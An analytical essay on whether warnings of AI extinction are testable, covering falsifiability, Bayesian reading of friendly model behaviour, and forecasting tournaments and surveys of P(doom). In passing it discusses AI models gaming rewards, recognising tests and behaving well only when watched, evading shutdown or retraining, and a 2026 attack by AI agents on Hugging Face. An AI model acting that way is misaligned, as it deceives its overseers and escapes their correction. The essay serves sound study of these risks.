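*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article by Milton Mueller in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, treats AGI as an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology. Mueller, who teaches public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks computer scientists are so absorbed in how AI works that they misjudge its place in society and history. In four decades of studying information technology, he had never before seen people greet a technology as a harbinger of doom. But that could be because people are overreacting to AI or because AI is unlike earlier technologies.

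Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature more systematically. They searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024, found 233 papers on AI and existential risk, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two reviewers read each paper. Many of the papers assumed without evidence that AI would become conscious or self-aware. Almost none discussed the chips, money, data centres and politics that any future AI depends on. The reviewers concluded that the futures described in these papers cannot be proven or disproven, only judged for plausibility.

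Their criticism of the 81 papers is convincing, but they left out books, blogs and commentaries, which they say dominate the debate. Much of the case that Coxon and Hubinger rely on appeared in those sources. That case also doesn't require a conscious machine, only one that pursues a goal effectively.

### What Popper asked for

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the mark of science after comparing two theories fashionable in the Vienna of his youth. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a certain amount, and in 1919 astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse. If they had found none, that would have counted heavily against the theory. Nothing people did could count against Alfred Adler's psychology, because it could explain any behaviour. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who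 gives his life trying to save it. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

Popper wanted to separate science from other kinds of thought, but he thought an untestable idea might still be true and that people might later find a way to test it.

Some warnings about AI meet his criterion and others don't. "AI could one day kill everyone" is unfalsifiable in principle, because it has no date and, like Coxon's sentence, depends on "could". "AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2030" is falsifiable, because it will be false if anyone is alive on 1 January 2031. If it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, so any record of such forecasts will contain only failures, however great the danger was.

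The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also falsifiable. It is wrong if somebody builds a superintelligence and people survive. But in practice it can't be tested before the event, because the decisive test is building a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

Many ordinary warnings have the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer thinks a new dam will burst when the reservoir is full. Nobody will fill it to test her theory while there is a town below, but engineers can fill it to a third of its height and measure the seepage. If her theory implies that a weak foundation should already leak at that height, she has made an intermediate prediction, meaning a forecast of something observable that should happen before the catastrophe if the theory is right. Finding no leak would be evidence against her theory.

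A test with a partly filled reservoir would not prove a dam safe, since a crack might open only when the reservoir is nearly full. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI poses the same problem, because engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between these two kinds of system. They compare future AI with Microsoft, which no one could easily shut down but which could not wipe out humanity either. They argue that AI systems of intermediate power would give people time to notice and correct problems. If so, tests on today's models are informative about later ones, though on Yudkowsky and Soares's view those tests may miss the problem that matters most.

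### Why a failed prediction need not sink a theory

Popper's criterion is harder to apply than it looks. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that nobody can test a scientific hypothesis in isolation, because a prediction always depends on other assumptions. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but not which.

Astronomers had met this problem in the 1840s, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Later he proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit by replacing Newton's theory.

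Le Verrier protected Newton's theory from awkward evidence both times, so that cannot have been his mistake. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its amendments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, as happened with Neptune. He called it degenerating if its defenders only explain facts after they are known. His example was Marxism, which had predicted that revolution would come first in the most industrialised countries. Marxists explained why it had come in Russia only after it happened.

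Yudkowsky and Soares made this kind of amendment when chatbots turned out to be friendly. They dropped any assumption that a system's conversation reveals its aims, and argued that a model trained "over and over" to sound friendly will do so whatever it is like inside. Duhem would allow this change, but Lakatos would ask what new fact the amended theory predicts.

Predicting something specialists have already seen does little to support a theory. Supporters sometimes credit Yudkowsky with predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in the way people score them, but researchers knew this long before, as one commenter showed under a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards a target and lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles. In 2004,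 a Lego robot that earned points for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight stretch.

A prediction that Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* in 2014 counts more strongly in the programme's favour. He warned that a sufficiently clever system might behave well during testing and badly once it was strong enough to get away with it. At the time no AI could tell a test from real use. Coxon and others now report that models do so routinely. This confirms only the first half of the prediction, since a model can recognise a test without being disposed to deceive anyone. But the theory's supporters did describe this new fact years in advance. By Lakatos's standard their record is mixed, because they also failed to expect systems that would understand ordinary requests as well as chatbots do.

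### Whether untestable means false

A claim isn't false just because it can't be tested. If no observation bears on whether AI will kill everyone, then none bears on whether it won't, and untestability can't be evidence against both. It does limit how confident anyone should be, since someone who is nearly certain of a claim that nobody can check needs some other good reason to be. Untestability is therefore a much stronger objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect everyone to die, than to Hubinger, who put the chance at above 10%.

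Defenders of the warnings often reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, a physicist cannot know in which minute a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but she can be almost certain that it will decay within an hour, because the chance that it will not is less than one in a billion billion.

Her confidence is justified because physicists have watched vast numbers of similar atoms decay. Similarly, climate scientists can't forecast the weather on a particular day in 2100, but their models for the climate of 2100 also predict the climate of 2040, which people will be able to check. A theory good enough to predict a disaster will usually predict some of the steps leading to it, though it need not predict them all. If a theory of AI disaster predicts none, its supporters should explain why AI is an exception.

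Several replies to the Mechanize essay dispute its demand for evidence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it silly to answer a logical argument about future systems by saying it lacks empirical evidence. But a valid argument proves its conclusion only if its premises are true, and some of the premises here concern how training works, which people can study now.

One such premise is an analogy with evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training, too, produces aims its designers did not choose. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can only alter genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly, much as learning adjusts a brain. They therefore expect a much closer match between what developers reward and what they get. The same commenter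 replied that the adjustments follow a rule simple enough to fit in a genome, and that developers choose what to reward largely by trial and error. Researchers could make progress on this disagreement by training models in different ways, recording in advance which aims they expect each model to acquire, and checking how often they were right.

Supporters who say that recent events have made them more worried are conceding, perhaps without realising it, that different events would have lowered their estimate of the danger. A critic can fairly ask which events those are.

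### When missing evidence becomes proof

A belief is self-sealing when the people who hold it explain away any evidence against it or count that evidence in its favour. Conspiracy theories are the usual examples. Someone who believes that the government faked an event may take the absence of documents as a sign of how thoroughly officials destroyed them. Team B, a panel that assessed Soviet weapons for the CIA in 1976, reasoned in a similar way about a system it could not find. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, sees parallels between this kind of thinking and belief in a machine that is smarter than people at everything, which he calls a dream "unmoored from reality".

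The philosopher Brian Keeley gave a more careful account in his 1999 paper *Of Conspiracy Theories*. He thought it could be reasonable to expect false evidence. A detective investigating a gang should expect some lies, though a geologist has no reason to suppose that rocks are trying to mislead her. Keeley thought the trouble comes as the years pass without proof, because the believer in a conspiracy has to suppose that more and more people are lying or incompetent, including journalists, judges, scientists and rival officials. Eventually he distrusts so many sources that he has no good grounds left for believing anything about public life.

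Lee Basham objected that this works only if the institutions deserve trust, which is what the conspiracy theorist disputes. Steve Clarke preferred Lakatos's test. By that standard, the reporters who investigated Watergate had a good conspiracy theory, because it kept leading them to new witnesses and documents.

An AI model falls somewhere between Keeley's rocks and his gang. It may not be hiding anything, but some suspicion is reasonable because developers have trained it to make a good impression and it can sometimes detect when they are testing it. Still, the belief that all current models are secretly hostile would face Keeley's difficulty. Its supporters would have to believe that every model keeps up the pretence and that safety teams at rival companies all miss it, even though some of them would love to expose it. Coxon and Hubinger fear future systems, so they don't have to explain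 away the good behaviour of present models.

### A friendly model, read two ways

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has hostile aims. She talks to it and finds it friendly. An optimistic colleague takes this as reassurance, and a pessimistic one takes it as a sign that the model is hiding something.

She can compare the two theories by asking how likely a friendly conversation would be if the model were harmless and if it were hostile. She might expect a harmless model to seem friendly 99% of the time and a hostile one 95% of the time, since both went through the same training. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.99, or 0.96, which lowers her estimate of the chance that the model is hostile from 10% to 9.6%. The friendly conversation should therefore reassure her only very slightly.

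The pessimist could be right only if a hostile model were more likely to seem friendly than a harmless one. Suppose he expects a hostile model to be friendly 99% of the time, and a harmless one to be rude 10% of the time because it has nothing to hide. A friendly conversation would then raise his estimate that the model is hostile from 10% to 10.9%. But a rude answer would lower it to 1.1%, because a harmless model is ten times as likely to give one. If he counts both friendliness and rudeness as signs of hostility, no conversation can count against his belief.

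The present estimate must equal the average of the estimates that an observation might lead to, weighted by how likely each result is. So if one result would raise the estimate, the opposite result must lower it. In the pessimist's example, the estimate has a 90.9% chance of rising to 10.9% and a 9.1% chance of falling to 1.1%, which averages to the present 10%.

A good test is one on which a hostile and a harmless model would probably behave differently. Researchers might give the model a chance to break rules when it believes nobody is watching. With invented but reasonable figures, the results would look like this:

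| What the researchers see | Chance if hostile | Chance if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly conversation | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| It breaks the rules, thinking itself unobserved | 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% |
| It keeps the rules, thinking itself unobserved | 60% | 98% | 0.61 | 6.4% |
| It breaks the rules after recognising the test | 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 14% |
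| It keeps the rules after recognising the test | 97% | 98% | 0.99 | 9.9% |

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is almost no evidence of safety. Better ways to conceal tests would therefore help sceptics as much as believers, because without them nobody can show that a model is safe.

Barnett and his co-authors dispute the point that training makes friendliness uninformative. They write that one could say the same of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since he might be planning to poison everyone. But people trust the colleague because they know of millions of office workers, hardly any of whom were poisoners, and not because of the cookies. Nobody has similar experience of superintelligent machines. A closer comparison would be a man whose employer had paid him for every cookie and dismissed everyone who brought none. We could learn little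 about his character from his baking.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about their starting estimates. If Yudkowsky began at 95% and Barnett at 0.1%, a friendly conversation with a ratio of 0.96 would leave them at 94.8% and 0.096%. Many conversations would help more if a hostile model sometimes revealed its hostility. If it did so once in a million conversations, the chance of three million passing without it happening would be only about 5%. This is a good reason to think that today's models, which are not skilled at hiding things, are not plotting mass murder, but it is weaker evidence about a system clever enough never to reveal its hostility.

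Evidence of bad behaviour also needs a rival theory for comparison. Suppose an attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 had a 5% chance of happening if AI agents are easy to control, a 50% chance if they often misbehave but people can correct them, and a 60% chance if they are on course to kill everyone. The attack would then favour the extinction theory over the first theory by 12 to 1, but over the second by only 1.2 to 1. It should trouble anyone who thought control was easy. Barnett and his co-authors already regarded cheating by AI systems as a plausible risk, so the attack gives them hardly any reason to move towards Yudkowsky's view.

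### What the two sides could test

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many AI researchers and executives, to find out where people disagree about AI. It used three language models to break each guest's opinions into premises and compare optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs compared contradicted each other. Beliefs about causes accounted for 40.1% of the underlying disagreements, forecasts for 25.7%, current facts for 19.0% and values for only 11.1%.

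One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks it is impossible to control a superintelligence permanently. They agree that extinction is unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage when others fail.

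The study covers the guests of a single podcast, and language models did most of the sorting. Still, it gives some grounds for hope, because evidence can change forecasts and beliefs about causes more easily than it can change values. It also offers a small check on the complaint that pessimists rely on long chains of reasoning. Across all its AI topics, pessimistic conclusions averaged 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47.

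Several steps in the extinction argument allow intermediate predictions that people could check within a few years:

| Step | Would support the warning | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces aims nobody chose | Models cheat more skilfully after developers penalise cheating | Newer models cheat less, even when they do not detect a test |
| AI research speeds itself up | Each generation arrives sooner without extra chips or staff | Progress levels off unless companies keep spending more |
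| Capable systems resist correction | Models in ordinary use evade shutdown or retraining | Stronger models accept correction as readily as weaker ones |
| Failures outgrow people's ability to contain them | Incidents become larger and take longer to stop | Defences catch up and incidents stay small |

It would be hard to maintain that a disaster was close if all four results supported the sceptics. Four results against them would be strong reason to expect a loss of control, but would not prove that nobody would survive it. The results might also come late. Bareis and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's suggestion that clear signs of AGI may appear only in the last two years before it arrives.

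### What would change a sceptic's mind

Sceptics' own theories should face the same test. Andreessen asks believers for a hypothesis that evidence could refute, but his own main claim does not meet that standard. He wrote that AI has no goals and will not want to kill anyone, because it is computer code and not a living thing. If this is true by definition, no behaviour by any machine could count against it.

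Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem when they attribute AI misbehaviour to "human drives". People have lied, stolen, seized power and committed genocide, so almost anything terrible an AI did would fit this theory. Models given strange inputs designed to confuse them can behave in ways that are not human at all, but Barnett and colleagues dismiss these results because a superintelligence would not normally face such inputs. Human drives would not be especially reassuring either. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a single superintelligent person with ordinary selfish preferences would also be very dangerous.

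Their essay makes one claim that later events could show to be wrong. They write that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. If they are right, models should become still more controllable as they improve. The attack on Hugging Face and the slight rise in Anthropic's rating of the risk from its own models are some evidence against this claim, and a few more years like 2026 would be strong evidence against it.

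El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, comes closer than most sceptics to setting out what would change his mind. He lists three things that the extinction argument requires and that nobody had observed by November 2025: AI that keeps improving itself without human help, AI with strategic awareness of its own, and dangerous misalignment that developers cannot correct. He thinks sixty years without any of them should make people more sceptical. The mathematician I. J. Good described self-improving machines in 1965, but for most of the time since, computers were far too weak for anyone to attempt one. We would expect those decades to pass without any of the three whether or not the extinction argument is right, so they are almost no evidence either way, while the last few years are much better evidence.

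He also cites figures that appear to show slowing progress. Between 2021 and 2025, yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The gains would have shrunk whether progress was slowing down or speeding up, because the leading models were by then getting around 90% of the answers right and had only about ten points left to gain. This observation therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the friendly conversation.

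Believers complain that sceptics change what evidence they will accept after seeing the results. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that when researchers show a model behaving dangerously in the laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Sometimes that objection is right, since a researcher can coax a model into almost anything, but sceptics could say beforehand what kind of experiment they would accept. El Louadi's list needs the same precision. AI already does some of the work of building its successors, and he does not specify how much it would have to do, or for how long, before he counted it as self-improvement. If he chooses the threshold after seeing the results, he will be doing what Barnett and his co-authors accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of.

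## Whether a probability of extinction means anything

The two sides' starting estimates of the probability of disaster are so far apart that friendly chatbots and a hacked company have hardly brought them closer. A third group of critics thinks such estimates, which insiders call P(doom), are worthless. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, a columnist imagined insiders announcing their figures to one another, from "an under 10% guy" to somebody above 50%, and wondered where the numbers came from. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that a figure of 10% was "not unreasonable", added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)*.

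Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this view in late July 2024, before the September alarm, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, but not to people making them as research or companies using them privately. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because others can decline the bet. But a government that stops a company from releasing a model has to justify this to people who would have gained from the release, and it can't do so with a figure that the forecaster is unable to explain.

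### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it: from past cases, from a theory, or from the forecaster's own judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. They have to decide which drivers count as similar, but a different choice might change the estimate by only a fifth or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

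A theory can give a probability for something nobody has seen. There is no record of an asteroid wrecking a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because the system is purely physical, whereas the future of AI depends on inventions and governments. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much weaker than the astronomers', and the estimates would not show whether people could control such an AI.

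That leaves judgement, which they describe in a heading as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons participants in a large forecasting tournament gave for their estimates, and found the kind of speculation anyone might produce. In one scenario, AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. In another, it looks for resources in space and leaves the Earth alone.

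This division is a little too neat, since an estimate can draw on all three sources at once. A forecaster could break the argument for extinction into five steps, and tests on real models would give her some evidence about the early ones. But if she could say only that each step had a 30% to 70% chance, given the steps before it, the probability of all five could be anywhere from 0.2% to 17%.

It is also often unclear what event a figure refers to. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could possibly be "similarly bad" to extinction, a phrase he takes from Samuel Marks. A reader who commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the subtler problem that AI has no baseline risk that leaves out human efforts to prevent harm. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect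 it, and then decide whether to try. But AI exists only through human effort, and the companies that build it also work on controlling it, since customers want products that obey them. One forecaster may say 2% because he expects governments to act on the danger, while another who agrees with him about everything else says 30% because she assumes they won't.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, which would make any argument based on its current limits out of date. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that restrictions based on harms nobody has yet seen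 need a stronger justification than other rules, though they did not rule them out. In September, after Hubinger's post, they published another essay arguing that alignment alone cannot make AI safe. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they did not respond directly to Hubinger's 10% figure.

### How to score a forecast

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain her estimate if her earlier forecasts were good. To compare records, forecasting researchers commonly use the Brier score, where lower is better. For each question, they count 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the probability the forecaster gave, and square the result. If she gave a 70% chance of rain, her score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if it rained and (0 − 0.7)², or 0.49, if it stayed dry.

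Suppose an event has a true probability p and she says q. Her average score over many such events is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

If a forecaster is penalised by the square of her error, she does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If she believes p but states q, her expected penalty rises by (q − p)².

If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% averages a Brier score of 0.0099 and one who says 10% averages 0.0180, where lower is better. Luck can easily hide that difference of 0.0081 per question. The 1% forecaster gains a lead of 0.0099 each time the event doesn't happen, but loses 0.17 if it happens once, which cancels the lead from about 17 questions where it didn't.

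The likelihood ratio is a quicker way to tell the two apart. If fifty similar but independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is about 61%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 0.5%. So if none happens, the evidence favours the 1% forecaster by about 117 to 1.

Forecasts of extinction can't produce a record like this. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If people survive the decade, the first had given survival a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. A listener who had thought them equally credible would now favour the first by about 52% to 48%. Even if the risk stayed the same from one decade to the next, people would have to survive for 500 years before the evidence favoured the first forecaster by 117 to 1.

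Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim, that a track record can't show that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under the Brier score. It would still take about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

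These numbers are so large because only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%, and the two forecasters give identical answers to the other 99. If every question concerned a one-in-a-million event, and none of the events happened in 500 questions, the results would favour the first forecaster by about 150 to 1. So exaggeration about rare events can be detected if forecasters are asked about hundreds of them. An engineer who predicts failures in thousands of bridges could be tested this way, but nobody can assemble hundreds of separate occasions on which humanity might die out.

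For unlikely events, the logarithmic score also penalises estimates that are too low much more heavily than estimates that are too high. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this encourages unsure forecasters to choose a figure near the top of their range.

### Two attempts to make people agree

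From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and how to improve it, ran the largest test of such estimates. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people with top records in scored tournaments, and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast and debated in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

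The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The method had matched ordinary scoring on questions about Covid-19 policies, where researchers could check the answers, but nobody can check it on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published results give future participants an obvious figure to copy, so later forecasts might converge even if nobody has learned anything new.

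The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts also differed greatly among themselves, with a quarter saying 12% or more and a quarter saying 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the tournament, although they could earn money by persuading others. The figures are now dated, since participants made their final changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

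In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls between 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts whom the organisers found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

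The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments were not why they had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the deadlock. The odds formula implies that someone would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12% to 20%.

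Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. To find better questions, the institute has since interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drawn up 75 more, published in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024).

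The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields. Their odds that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years were also similar, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. They differed mainly over the pace of change. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

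The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began from the arrival of humans, who drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. A few weeks of argument can't settle which comparison is better, so the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about past cases.

One commenter on the study concluded, more harshly, that if a long argument about the future fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it is probably too weak to overcome the general rule that such arguments are wrong. That is a reasonable rule, but superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the next few months or years, where predicting little change is usually right. The habit of predicting little change would also make them slow to recognise a real exception.

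### What short-term accuracy says about the century

By mid-2025, the answers were known for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts.

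Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. The tests are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
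|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Language models improved faster than expected, which probably explains most of all four results. A ratio of around 3 or 4 in the experts' favour is therefore a fairer measure of the evidence than the figure of about 65 to 1 produced by multiplying the four ratios, which would be valid only if the results were independent. The results still weaken a claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, because the experts were less inaccurate about AI than the superforecasters. The essay had recommended the superforecasters' estimates to anyone who insisted on using either group's.

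The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so it does not follow that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Nor do the forecasters seem to underestimate every technology. Both groups expected much more progress in clean energy than occurred. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

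The missed forecasts should most worry people who thought the danger was small because human-level AI was a century away. But the sceptics in the 2023 study already thought such AI likely by 2100, so its early arrival wouldn't contradict the main reasons for their low estimates. They doubted that AI would develop goals that led to extinction, thought it would remain hard to kill everyone, and expected society to respond to warning signs. Progress on a mathematics test is no evidence about any of these, except that faster progress would leave people less time to respond. It seems to cast much more doubt on the sceptics' median date of 2450.

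The two simple rules don't help with extinction either. A rule that always predicts no change will be right about human survival every year until humans die out. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* uses a similar base rate when it argues that any estimate should start from zero because humans have never died out. But nobody would be alive to record human extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find none, whether the danger was large or small.

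### Estimates from 2026

The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Such a disaster could leave more than seven billion survivors, so these are not estimates of extinction. Panelists answered for two versions of the future. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median experts answered as follows:

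| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To turn the last column into a single figure, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. If she thinks the chance is one in four and treats every other future as slow, her figure for 2100 is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. In an earlier round, the average expert on the panel thought that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid version best matched events. That is a forecast of what panelists will say, and they may disagree about what they are seeing, so it isn't the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress, though it is easy to misread that way. *Introducing LEAP* records that the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

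Superforecasters were sometimes more worried than experts. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The panelists answered a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

People can check forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens, unlike forecasts of extinction. Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, is now involved in a project in which AI systems forecast such disasters. Harford reports that it covers disasters ranging from losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe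 from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. These figures are close to the human experts', but if the systems had read earlier human forecasts, their agreement may add little evidence that the figures are right.

Results on small disasters may also be a poor guide to the largest. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has killed too few people for anyone to establish a trend. Extrapolating anyway would probably give a minute chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to today's AI rather than the future systems that people fear.

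Surveys reach many more people than panels do, but each person puts in much less effort. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2022 poll, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The result is a range because the survey asked about the danger in several ways.

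In one version, which 1,321 researchers answered, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was about three times as high because a minority gave very large figures. Only the median describes what the typical researcher thinks, but a journalist could report either number that way.

Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% when asked a similar question beforehand. The wording was slightly different and AI had improved since the earlier survey, but most of the gap probably arose because worried people go to such events. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same thing happens more mildly among AI researchers, many of whom chose the field because they believed AI could change the world. They also say the AI Impacts surveys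 miss the views of people who didn't reply. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that critics have underestimated its method, partly because its own earlier descriptions were too brief.

### Whether declining to give a number avoids a judgement

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Suppose flood insurance costs a household 1% of its home's value each year. If the owners say nobody can know the chance of a flood and decline the policy, they are acting as though the chance were too low to justify the price. Refusing to name a number makes their assumption harder for others to question. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding this basic point about probability.

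They largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and object only to governments relying on figures without good support. But their essay contains judgements of the kind they criticise. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could know this if nobody could estimate the risk. The essay doesn't contain an answer, because they left the argument for a later one. They also comment on Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called 15% optimistic. They say that figure is about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic, which implies that an optimist's figure would be around 0.015%.

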